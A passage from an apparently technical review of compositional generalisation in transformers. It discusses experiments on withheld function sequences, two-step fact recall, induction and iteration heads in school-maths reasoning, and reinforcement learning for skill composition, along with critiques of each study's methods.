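Even on a solvable task, training may not find the right values. It tends to spread the weight over all available terms, so $f_{12}$ accounts for part of each training answer and is then missing for new pairs. In the addition task, this multiplies the answers to new pairs by

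$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}$$

Here *S* is the share of the representation that encodes each single part, and *p* is the number of symbols that training combines with every other symbol. If the share is 0.4 for each part and 0.2 for the pair, and training combines only the symbol for zero with every other symbol, *m* is 2/3 and the model outputs 4.67 instead of 7. With four such symbols, the output rises to 6.2. Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same kind of shrinkage in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on pairs of images.

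These networks also learned shortcuts in another task, where a context determined which of two features mattered. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers, and the networks did worse than chance on the withheld combinations.

The theorem shows that a separate direction for each concept isn't enough when the answer depends on how the concepts combine. It doesn't set a limit for language models, because a transformer changes its representations during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld acknowledge that other ways of learning could overcome the restriction.

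### New sequences of known functions

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. One version of the experiment uses six random lookup tables, each of which replaces every letter with a different one. The other uses six string functions:

| Function | What it does |
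|---|---|
| Sort | Puts the letters in alphabetical order |
| Shift | Replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet |
| Filter | Keeps only the vowels |
| Mode | Returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first if several tie |
| Concatenate | Joins two strings |
| Union | Lists each letter once, in order of first appearance |

The prompt names between two and six functions and gives an input string. No function occurs twice, so six functions give 30 possible sequences of length two and 720 of length six. Pruthi and colleagues randomly withheld a fifth of the sequences from training. They trained direct models on final outputs only and step-by-step models on the output of every function. Both kinds scored 90–100% on new strings when the sequence of functions had appeared in training.

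On withheld sequences of lookup tables, the direct models scored exactly 0% at every length from two to six, while the step-by-step models were nearly perfect. A model with 12 layers instead of three showed the same pattern.

You might suspect that the final outputs don't contain enough information to work out a withheld sequence. For pairs of lookup tables, they almost always do. Suppose the sequence "*f*, then *g*" is missing, but the training data include "*h*, then *g*", "*h*, then *k*" and "*f*, then *k*". Every table is reversible, so you can calculate the missing sequence:

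$$g \circ f = (g \circ h)\circ(k \circ h)^{-1}\circ(k \circ f)$$

On the right, *h* and *k* cancel out. The data therefore allowed a solution that the direct models didn't find.

### Different sequences that compute the same function

Direct models did much better with the string functions, especially on long sequences. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to composition equivalence, which means that two different sequences compute the same function. Take the string "banana":

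| Sequence | After the first function | After the second function |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, then mode | aaabnn | a |
| Mode, then sort | a | a |

Sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same output as doing the two steps in reverse, because sorting doesn't change which letter is most frequent and a single letter is already sorted. A model trained on one order can therefore answer correctly on the other without combining the two functions, as long as it treats the two instructions alike.

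Other sequences give the same output only for some strings. "Filter, then mode" and "mode, then filter" both turn "banana" into "a". For "pepper", the first gives "e", while the second finds "p" and then deletes it.

To test their explanation, Pruthi and colleagues supplemented the lookup tables with a function that returns its input unchanged. This function can go anywhere in a sequence without changing the result, so each sequence gains equivalents. With random splits, the direct models' accuracy on withheld sequences rose from zero to nearly perfect. In another test, with six tables and seven places for the extra function, a model had to train on about four or five of the seven versions to succeed on the others.

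They also grouped the 720 sequences of string functions by equivalence and varied how many withheld sequences had an equivalent in the training data:

| Withheld sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct models |
|---|---|
| 100% | 78.2% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 0% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 with a billion parameters also depended on shared equivalences.

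These groups are very broad, since Pruthi and colleagues linked two sequences if they gave the same output for at least 1% of 1,000 strings. With a stricter cutoff, sequences that agree on many strings can end up on opposite sides of the split:

| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy, no shared groups | Accuracy, all groups shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
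| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

A model could reach any of these scores, even the 84% in the last row, without combining functions. If it treated each new sequence as a similar one from training, it could score up to 95% in that row. The scores of 8%, 28% and 68% are also below what such imitation could achieve at their cutoffs.

In the string experiment, the groups often differ in which functions come last, so withholding a group also withholds certain endings. Some of the drop in accuracy could come from these unfamiliar endings. The lookup tables are cleaner evidence, because the split was random and a check on 1,000 strings found no two sequences that computed the same function.

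Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama 3 8B. They chose nine programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with six solutions each, and asked the model to predict the programs' outputs. Fine-tuning on four solutions to a problem substantially improved predictions for the other two, even when random strings replaced the function names. Fine-tuning only on other programs helped little for most problems. However, solutions to the same problem can share code as well as compute the same function, and Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement.

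They recommend counting a sequence as new only if it computes a function that no training sequence computes. By that standard, many reported successes of direct models may not be compositional generalisation.

### Familiar functions in unfamiliar positions

Models can also fail because a function appears somewhere new. If "sort" always came first in training, a model may not be able to apply it last. Pruthi and colleagues call this aspect of the data module coverage, and measure the change between training and testing as

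$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{test}}(T_j)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\big)$$

Here $T_j$ is the function at position *j* in a sequence of *k* functions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if each function is as common at that position in testing as in training. It is large if a function is common there in testing but was rare there in training.

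For each position, half of the functions were more common in training and the other half were more common in testing. Accuracy fell steadily as this difference grew, in both step-by-step and direct models. On lookup tables, step-by-step models that represent absolute positions were more sensitive to the difference than those that represent the distance between tokens.

A strong bias also reduces the number of distinct training sequences from 360 to 50, so Pruthi and colleagues trained other models on equally few sequences without the bias. Having fewer distinct sequences caused part of the drop for string functions, while almost all of the drop for lookup tables came from the change in positions.

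Step-by-step models trained on sequences of six functions also did well only on sequences of similar length. Training on every step is therefore not enough to teach a model to use a function in any position, and the nearly perfect scores on withheld sequences depend on the models having seen each function in many positions.

### Facts that a model has to store twice

The functions in these experiments are operations on strings, but looking up a fact is also a function, and a model can learn invented facts from scratch. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, gave 2,000 invented entities 20 facts each and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on two-step questions that used only about 95% of the facts, so the model learned the other 5% only in isolation.

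The training data contained 7.2 two-step examples for every fact used in them, and the model fitted this data after about 14,000 training steps. Until then, it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of the withheld questions about the same facts. It answered almost all of them correctly after about 50 times as many training steps, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking. The model never learned to combine the isolated facts, even after two million training steps.

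Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to how much the model has to store. To memorise everything, it must store an average of 8.2 items per fact, made up of the fact itself and 7.2 two-step examples. To answer in two steps, it needs at most two copies of each fact. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pushes the model towards the solution that stores less, and increasing it made the model generalise sooner.

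The need for two copies also explains the failure on isolated facts. Wang and colleagues found, using the logit lens and patching, that the model's lower layers produced the intermediate answer by layer 5 and its upper layers then looked up the second fact. For the question about the Sydney Opera House, the lower layers would produce "Australia", and the upper layers would need a copy of the fact that Australia's capital is Canberra. If that fact never served as a second step in training, nothing made the model store it in those layers. Consistent with this, the intermediate answer appeared at layer 5 for isolated facts, but the model got the final answer wrong.

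Two further experiments support this explanation. When Wang and colleagues made the first four layers share their weights with the last four, the model learned to combine isolated facts, though slowly. An ordinary transformer also learned to compare isolated facts, such as two people's ages. It could look up both ages at once in its lower layers, so it needed no second copy of the facts.

Long training isn't always necessary. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes models that share weights across layers and are trained on every isolated fact in both positions, each time combined with a fact from the ordinary two-step examples. These models developed the same reasoning path in fewer training steps. But the extra examples mean the facts are no longer isolated, so this doesn't solve the problem of using a fact in a role it never had in training.

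### Presenting a fact where the second step needs it

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, changed only how the model sees single facts. They used a smaller set of 200 entities and 20 relations and added a second version of each fact, which starts with a meaningless placeholder. In terms of the opera house question, the training examples look like this:

| Example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
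|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step question | Opera House | country | capital | Canberra |
| Ordinary fact | Australia | capital | – | Canberra |
| Fact with placeholder | placeholder | Australia | capital | Canberra |

In a two-step question, the model forms the intermediate answer at position 2 and looks up the second fact at position 3. The placeholder moves "Australia" and "capital" to these positions. With the placeholder added, the model eventually answered all the two-step questions about isolated facts, although none of those facts had appeared in a two-step example.

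Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the training data:

| Placeholder versions of facts used in two-step examples | Placeholder versions of isolated facts | Two-step examples | Combining isolated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All | Yes | Complete success |
| Yes | Some | Yes | Partial success |
| No | All | Yes | Failure |
| Yes | All | No | Failure |

The third row shows that presenting isolated facts in the right position isn't enough if the facts in two-step examples don't also appear in that format. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects isolated facts to the procedure the model learns from the two-step examples.

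This is plausible, but the paper reports only accuracy and doesn't trace the procedure inside the trained model. It also doesn't test the same extra examples with the placeholder at the end, which would separate the effect of position from the effect of a second format. On the larger set of 2,000 entities, accuracy on isolated facts had started to rise but was still imperfect when training ended.

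### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added a different kind of training example. For each intermediate answer, they trained the model to repeat it, so "Australia" leads to "Australia". They call these examples an identity bridge, which is not the same as the bridge subspace of Song and colleagues. Their models could answer two-step questions after training only on single facts and these repetitions.

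For a simplified one-layer model, Lin and colleagues prove that this works when there is one relation for each step and many entities. The model gives every input token a row of scores for the possible outputs and adds up the rows. To answer the opera house question, the row for the opera house has to favour Canberra over other capitals, but no training example requires this. A reduced version of the calculation shows why it happens anyway. Let the rows be the inputs "Opera House" and "Australia", and the columns the outputs "Australia" and "Canberra":

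$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lVert W\rVert_* = \sqrt{3 + s^2 + 2\,|1-s|}$$

The training examples fix three entries of the matrix $W$ at 1 but don't determine *s*, the score that links the opera house to Canberra. Gradient descent on this model favours a small nuclear norm $\lVert W\rVert_*$, the sum of the matrix's singular values. The norm is about 2.24 when *s* = 0 and 2 when *s* = 1, so training creates a link from the opera house to Canberra.

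Without the repetitions, the lower-left entry is also unconstrained. Setting it and *s* to zero also gives a norm of 2, so the link no longer lowers the matrix's norm. The full proof covers the remaining entries and shows that the model then fails on every two-step question.

Lin and colleagues call their solution a shortcut because the model links the opera house directly to Canberra, without identifying Australia as an intermediate step. This direct link is ambiguous when a subject has several relations. The opera house might lead to one city through its country and another through its architect, and its row would raise both cities' scores. Accuracy was nearly perfect with one relation for the first step, but fell as the number rose to nine. The accuracy of GPT-2 and of models in the style of LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma fell in much the same way as the simplified model's. This suggests that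 they rely on the same shortcut, but doesn't prove it.

Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights restored much of the accuracy in GPT-2. The hidden state after "Opera House, country" also moved closer to the one for "Australia", as expected if the model had begun to find the intermediate answer. The repetitions therefore need not always lead to a shortcut.

When Venuto and Venuto tried repetitions without two-step examples, their model answered no two-step questions correctly. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' results because the tasks differ. Lin and colleagues used up to nine relations for the first step and only one for the second, while Venuto and Venuto used 20 for either step. A direct link from subject to answer is therefore much less useful in Venuto and Venuto's data.

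Lin and colleagues rely on training to create an association that no example demonstrates. Venuto and Venuto instead teach the model to combine some facts, then extend this ability to others. Their comparison omits one useful case, adding the repetitions while keeping the two-step examples.

### Can hidden states predict success?

If researchers could measure how well a model's hidden states combine, they might be able to predict its performance on new combinations. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, propose a measure called homomorphism error:

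$$\text{HE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[d\big(\Phi(e_1 \circ e_2),\ \Phi(e_1) \star \Phi(e_2)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the hidden state for an expression, *d* is the squared distance, and ⋆ is an operation that An and Du fit to the data. The error is low if the state for "jump twice" can be calculated from the states for "jump" and "twice".

Researchers trained small transformers to carry out commands such as "jump twice then look" and tested them on much longer ones with 5 to 12 actions. Adding up to 15 meaningless words to the training commands lowered average accuracy from about 47% to 42% and raised the homomorphism error for words like "twice" from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve fitted to these averages explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. Penalising homomorphism error during training improved accuracy (*p* = 0.023).

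The correlation covers a range of only about five percentage points, and the way An and Du calculate the error is a bigger problem. They define the state for the combined expression as the average of its parts:

$$h_{\text{jump twice}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(h_{\text{jump}} + h_{\text{twice}}\big)$$

In the training penalty, the fitted operation receives the states for both parts of a phrase like "jump twice", so it can reach zero error by averaging them, whatever the model has learned. In the general definition for words like "twice", the operation receives only the state for "jump", so the error depends on how well that state predicts the state for "twice". Meaningless words could make this prediction harder without affecting how the model combines the two words.

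The measure may still be useful as a sign of noisy training, but the experiment doesn't establish that compositional structure in hidden states predicts success. A better test would use a state the model itself computes for the whole expression, and would withhold particular combinations from training instead of only testing longer commands.

### What this means for copying

In Song and colleagues' copying experiment, the test sequences looked unfamiliar but required the same operation as every training sequence. The experiment therefore showed that a learned combination works on new content, but didn't test whether the model could connect its previous-token head to a different later operation.

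With lookup tables, Pruthi and colleagues' direct models scored at least 90% on new strings for trained sequences, but zero on withheld sequences of the same tables. Success at copying new segments, even very unusual ones, is therefore no evidence that a model can combine copying with another rule in a new way.

The experiments on facts also suggest why copying works so readily on new content. An induction head needs no stored list of tokens, whereas the upper layers in Wang and colleagues' model need a copy of every fact they use. For isolated facts, the lower layers supplied a readable intermediate answer, but the upper layers had no stored copy of the fact they needed next. Even if heads in different layers share a format, as the common bridge representation hypothesis proposes, the later component must still be able to carry out its step for that input.

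For a direct test, researchers could train a model to copy, to shift letters, and to combine each of these with other functions, but never to copy and then shift. Given "A B C … A B", the model would have to find "C" and answer "D". The researchers would need to check that no training sequence requires the same function, and that each operation appears during training in the position where the test uses it.

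Controlled training can show that a combination is new and that a change in the data caused a model to succeed or fail, but not how often large pretrained models have the same difficulty. Ordinary text presents many facts in several formats and positions, and Lin and colleagues argue that models learn to repeat words during pretraining, which may serve as an identity bridge. The small models' failures are most informative about training on final answers alone, because models trained on every step succeeded on the same withheld sequences.

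## Composition with written steps

Once a model has written down an intermediate answer, it processes that answer like any other token, starting from the first layer. A model that has written "Australia" can find the capital with the same layers it uses for any other question about Australia. It doesn't need a second copy of the fact, which is what Wang and colleagues' small models lacked. But the model also has to find the right earlier result in the text and use it in the next calculation.

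### Copied and computed numbers

Suppose a shop has 7 boxes of 12 apples, throws away 9 apples and packs the rest in bags of 5. To find the number of bags, a model could write three steps:

| Step | Copied from the question | Copied from an earlier step | Computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 12 = 84 | 7, 12 | – | 84 |
| 84 − 9 = 75 | 9 | 84 | 75 |
| 75 ÷ 5 = 15 | 5 | 75 | 15 |

The model also has to choose the operation for each step, which is neither copying nor arithmetic.

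Worked solutions in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, usually contain even more copying. Each step states a calculation, repeats it inside brackets and then repeats the result, so the first step would contain the numbers 7, 12, 7, 12, 84 and 84. The final answer appears again on its own line. Including that line, the three steps contain 19 numbers, and the model has to compute only three of them.

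An induction head could supply some of the other 16. When the model repeats "7 × 12" inside the brackets, the head can find the earlier "7 ×" and copy the 12 that followed it. Other copies don't follow this pattern. After the closing bracket in the second step, the model has to repeat 75, but a head that matched only the bracket would find the one in the first step and copy 84. Starting the second step with 84 also requires the model to identify 84 as the number of apples needed at that point.

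### Removing heads on school mathematics

Song and colleagues tested whether models need induction heads for written reasoning. They gave each model ten solved GSM8K questions and then a new one, and removed heads as they had in the tasks with names and labels. They also made a symbol set from 12 GSM8K questions by replacing names and objects with strings such as "@%" and drawing new numbers. In one of these questions, a boy has 15 "#$" and his brother has 2 fewer, and the model must work out how many they have together.

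The table shows accuracy on 100 questions from each set. Both models have 5,120 heads, so 250 heads are about 5% of the total.

| Model and questions | All heads | 150 induction heads removed | 150 random heads removed | 250 induction heads removed | 250 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B, GSM8K | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama2-70B, symbols | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
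| Llama3-70B, GSM8K | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Llama3-70B, symbols | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

Removing induction heads greatly reduced Llama2-70B's accuracy on both GSM8K and the symbol set. In the name and classification tasks, by contrast, the same kind of removal had little effect on ordinary prompts. This difference makes sense if written reasoning requires copying, both in problems about apples and in problems about "@%". Llama3-70B fits this account less well. With 150 heads removed, it did almost as well as before on GSM8K but lost about a third of its accuracy on the symbol set. It may have more ways to copy ordinary words and numbers, though the experiment doesn't identify any.

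They also tested Llama2-7B, but it started at only 0.11 on GSM8K, so there was little accuracy to lose.

Despite the strange symbols, the symbol set was easier than the original questions for all three models. One reason is that Song and colleagues deliberately chose questions that Llama2-7B had answered correctly. Another may be that the solved examples in a prompt come from the same 12 templates as the test question. Song and colleagues describe the examples as ten "unique template realizations", but don't state whether they excluded the test question's template. If they used ten different templates and chose the test template at random, 10 of every 12 prompts would contain a solution to the same problem with other numbers. If they instead chose every template at random, the share would be

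$$1 - \left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^{10} \approx 58\%$$

A model with such an example in its prompt could follow the solution line by line and substitute the new numbers. Induction heads are well suited to this, so removing them could reduce accuracy on the symbol set even if they did not help pass 84 from one step to the next.

A failure to follow the answer format could also explain the results. Song and colleagues looked for the final number after a marker that the solved examples also use, so a model that did the sum correctly but no longer followed this format would score zero. They offer the copying of intermediate results only as "one possible explanation" and leave a full investigation to future work. Sorting the errors by type would help. If a damaged model writes 7 × 12 = 84 and then starts the next step with 48, it has failed to copy, whereas 7 × 12 = 74 would be a failure to calculate.

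These three models also date from 2023 and 2024, so their results may not carry over to newer models trained to reason at length.

### A circuit for repeating a step

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained transformers small enough to show how attention can fetch what each written step needs. They studied tasks in which a model reads a list of inputs and updates a state once for each input:

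$$s_t = F(s_{t-1},\, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the *t*-th input, $s_t$ is the state after step *t*, and *F* is the same function at every step. In the parity task, the state is 0 if the model has seen an even number of ones so far and 1 if it has seen an odd number. For the list 1, 0, 1, 1, the model writes the states 1, 1, 0, 1. Suppose it has written two of them and needs the third:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
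|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | end of input | 1 | 1 | ? |

The previous state is the token at position 7, so it is already in the hidden state there. The model still has to find the third input, which it does in four stages:

1. An attention head in the first layer attends to the end-of-input token and retrieves its position, 5.
2. The first feed-forward block calculates 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
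3. An attention head in the second layer attends to position 3 and retrieves the input there, 1.
4. The second feed-forward block combines this input with the previous state and produces 0.

For a list of length *L*, the subtraction is $(L+t)-(L+1)+1 = t$, so the same procedure works for every length. Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head, although it involves two heads and a feed-forward block between them. An iteration head finds a position by counting, unlike an induction head, which matches tokens.

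The researchers trained models with two layers and one head per layer on lists of up to 32 inputs. The attention patterns were as described above and hardly changed with the input values. Accuracy remained perfect when they blocked all attention except the two expected links, but fell almost to chance when they blocked either link.

The part of the model that fetches inputs is also separable from the function *F*. Cabannes and colleagues trained a model to copy its inputs, then retrained only the second feed-forward block on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. In another experiment, they first trained a model on a task that looks harder: multiplying the state by the input, adding 1 and taking the remainder after division by 11. After 200 passes on this task, the model needed fewer than 100 more to learn parity, while a model trained only on parity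 needed about 1,000.

A proposed explanation for why parity is hard to learn from scratch is that it has many solutions, which pull the weights in different directions. The order of the inputs doesn't affect parity, so a model can go through them in order or add up all the ones at once. The remainder task has fewer solutions because its answer depends on the order.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to fetch values for one written calculation and reuse the same attention pattern for another. However, the circuit doesn't closely match the common bridge representation hypothesis. The first head's output passes through a feed-forward block that does the subtraction, so the second head doesn't need to read from the subspace the first head wrote to.

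Some models solved these tasks without an iteration head. With small hidden states, some models attended only to every other input and used the first layer to store each input together with its neighbour. In one setting of the parity task, with 32-dimensional hidden states, models that answered immediately did better than models that wrote steps.

A school problem also requires more of a model than the parity task. There, the previous result is always the current token, the next input is always one place further along, and the function never changes. In the apple problem, the model has to select the numbers and the operations to apply to them. Cabannes and colleagues expect large models to develop similar circuits, but they didn't look for any.

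### When one pair of functions is missing

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that written reasoning works only on problems close to the training data. They trained models to apply two functions to short strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. To apply F1 and then F2 to HUSP, the model writes the intermediate string UHFC and then the answer HFCU.

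They trained on some pairs of functions and tested on others:

| Training pairs | Test pair | Intermediate step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1–F2, F2–F1, F2–F2 | F1–F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1–F1, F1–F2, F2–F1 | F2–F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1–F2 | F2–F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2–F1 | F1–F2 | 0% | 100% |

The first two rows appear to contradict Pruthi and colleagues, whose step-by-step models were nearly perfect on withheld sequences. The training data probably explain much of the difference. In the first row, every training problem that starts with F1 continues with F2, so a model can learn to always apply F2 after F1. It can ignore the second label and still make no errors in training. The second row allows the same shortcut because F2 is always followed by F1. In Pruthi and colleagues' training data, each of the six functions could usually be followed by any of several others, so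 the model had to use the label.

In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a model trained only on F1–F2 made this mistake when asked to apply F1 twice to "HUSP". It got the first step right, writing UHFC, but then wrote the label for F2 and gave HFCU. The correct answer was HUSP, because F1 moves each letter 13 places in a 26-letter alphabet, so applying it twice returns each letter to where it started.

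The last two rows show the opposite combination, a wrong step with a right answer. This is another case of composition equivalence, because changing the letters and moving them give the same result in either order. The written steps don't follow the instruction, and Zhao and colleagues call them unfaithful. But the answer follows from the steps, so they may accurately describe what the model did.

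Zhao and colleagues also added a third function for which order matters. Models trained on one order scored zero on both steps and answers for the reverse order. Models trained on three of the four possible pairs with this function got about 10% of the answers right on the missing pair.

They also support their argument with a theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

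Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected test error, $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the error on *n* training examples, and *B* is the largest possible error on one example. $\Delta$ measures the difference between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no examples in common. A withheld pair never occurs in training, so $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound is at least 2*B*, although no error can exceed *B*. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out any possible test error, so the evidence for the argument has to come from the experiments.

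### A small repair, and larger models

Zhao and colleagues found that a small amount of further training on the missing combination, about 0.015% of the data, quickly repaired the failure. They interpret this as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. But so few examples can't include the answers for all 456,976 four-letter strings, so the model must already have been able to apply the functions. It probably learned from the examples which one to apply.

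The models had similar trouble with length. After training on four-letter strings, they scored zero on strings of three or five letters. Another test used a model that had always applied F1 twice. When Zhao and colleagues asked it to apply F1 once to "AABD", it wrote extra letters and answered "AABD", the result of applying F1 twice. Packing strings together during training, so that the model saw a wider range of lengths, reduced the problem with string length.

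In a critical blog post, Sean Goedecke points out that the strategy of the paper is to train a small transformer of about 600,000 parameters. The current version also covers models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, with similar results, and two pretrained models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on the puzzles:

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs | 100% | 100% |
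| New pair of familiar functions | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One step, after training on two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps, after training on two | 0% | 0.26% |

Size alone therefore doesn't solve the problem in this experiment. But both models were fine-tuned on about 3 million examples of a very narrow task (24,000 steps of 128 examples), which could teach even a capable model to write two steps every time. The labels also meant nothing to the models before fine-tuning, so they could learn what F1 and F2 do only from the training data. Testing such models without fine-tuning, with both functions explained in words, would measure how well they reason under more usual conditions.

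### Learning to compose from rewards

In these experiments, models learned by imitating written solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own solutions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In most studies of composition, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Sceptics point out that the trained model's advantage over the original shrinks when both get many attempts at each problem. For example, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning might therefore only make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

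Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that models can learn a new skill by composing functions they already know. They use functions that transform strings, so they can control which functions and combinations a model has practised. Their published data include one set for a first stage of fine-tuning, two sets of 500,000 problems for reinforcement learning at levels 1 and 2 (one function or two), and a test set at level 8.

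*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that its authors say is in tension with this. They trained models on calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, and then used reinforcement learning on problems that chain three to five calculations. Accuracy on these problems improved substantially if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two calculations. Without them, accuracy didn't improve at all, even though the model could do each calculation separately.

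The two results may differ because of how often a model succeeds by accident. Suppose a model does every calculation correctly but passes the result on to the next one correctly only a tenth of the time. A chain of two has one such transfer, and a chain of five has four:

$$0.1^1 = 10\% \qquad\qquad 0.1^4 = 0.01\%$$

Reinforcement learning would have many correct solutions to reward with chains of two, but almost none with chains of five. Yuan and colleagues' data include problems with only two functions, whereas the reinforcement learning in *Select and Improve* started at three calculations.

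Results from *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fit this explanation. On chains of four string functions, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A model first trained on supervised examples of composition reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%, with half as many training tokens as the unsuccessful run. With only functions that preserve string length, accuracy was 48% after supervised training and 61% after reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement therefore came before reinforcement learning, from examples that showed how to compose.

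Practising each skill alone is often not enough for a model to combine them. Sun and colleagues found limited gains on combined problems, even though reinforcement learning had often brought accuracy on each separate skill above 69%. They did see some transfer when the two skills were conceptually close and the model had practised both enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

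*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses Yuan and colleagues' 24 string functions to study how written examples and rewards work together. Reinforcement learning again substantially improved accuracy on new compositions of different lengths.

### Longer chains and new structures

A longer chain is not necessarily a new kind of composition. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the two with Countdown, a game in which you combine given numbers to reach a target. They classified each solution by the order of its operations. Here are two solutions with four numbers:

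$$(1+3)\times(2+4) = 24 \qquad\qquad 20-\big(2\times(3+4)\big) = 6$$

The solution on the left is balanced because it combines two separate sums. The one on the right is right-heavy because each operation needs the result of everything to its right. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on and could use structures that hadn't appeared in training. They learned shallow, balanced structures before deep, unbalanced ones. Right-heavy structures remained harder than others of the same depth, possibly because a model writing the expression from left to right must write "20 −" before it has written the part that must equal 14.

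Success on problems with unfamiliar structures is better evidence of composition than success on problems with more numbers. Tests with unfamiliar structures also show that two problems with the same number of steps can differ considerably in difficulty.

*Composition-RL* (2026) tests larger models. Its authors link two problems so that the answer to one becomes a value in the other, use these pairs for reinforcement learning, and test on chains of three:

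| Parameters | Trained on single problems | Trained on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.27% | 69.39% |
| 8 billion | 46.42% | 73.73% |
| 14 billion | 70.09% | 80.35% |
| 30 billion | 58.49% | 78.38% |

Every model improved, and by up to 29 percentage points. Unlike the models in *Select and Improve*, though, these could already solve many chains without training on linked problems. Part of the gain may also come from solving the individual problems more reliably. If a model solves each of three problems with probability *p* and always passes the answers on correctly, it solves the chain with probability $p^3$. The 8-billion-parameter model's results then correspond to

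$$0.77^3 \approx 0.46 \qquad\qquad 0.90^3 \approx 0.73$$

so raising *p* from 77% to 90% would account for nearly the whole gain without any improvement in composition. This is a real possibility, because the models trained on linked pairs also did better on standard tests. To isolate composition, researchers would need to compare accuracy on a chain with accuracy on its separate parts, as in the compositionality gap.

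These models are all far smaller than the leading reasoning models, and outside researchers can't inspect the leading models' training data. The experiments show that rewards can improve composition under controlled conditions, but they don't show how much of a leading model's reasoning ability comes from that improvement.

### Changing a written step

A correct chain of steps doesn't prove that the model used them. Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which researchers corrupted or removed intermediate steps and the final answer often stayed the same. In one of their own fine-tuning experiments, step accuracy and answer accuracy improved at different times, so a model could learn to give the right answer before it could write the right steps.

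You can test whether the model uses a written intermediate answer by editing it. In the apple problem, you could stop the model after it writes 84, change the number to 86, and let it continue. If it writes 86 − 9 = 77, it used the written number. If it still arrives at 75, it either recalculated the product or kept the original value in its hidden states. The test doesn't require a probe or lens, because the intermediate answer is written in the text.

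The edit doesn't show which component carries the number forward. To find out, researchers could remove the model's induction heads and repeat the edit. If Song and colleagues' explanation is right, the model should then often fail to start the next step with 86, even when it can still do the subtraction. If it copies 86 but subtracts wrongly, the error would need another explanation.
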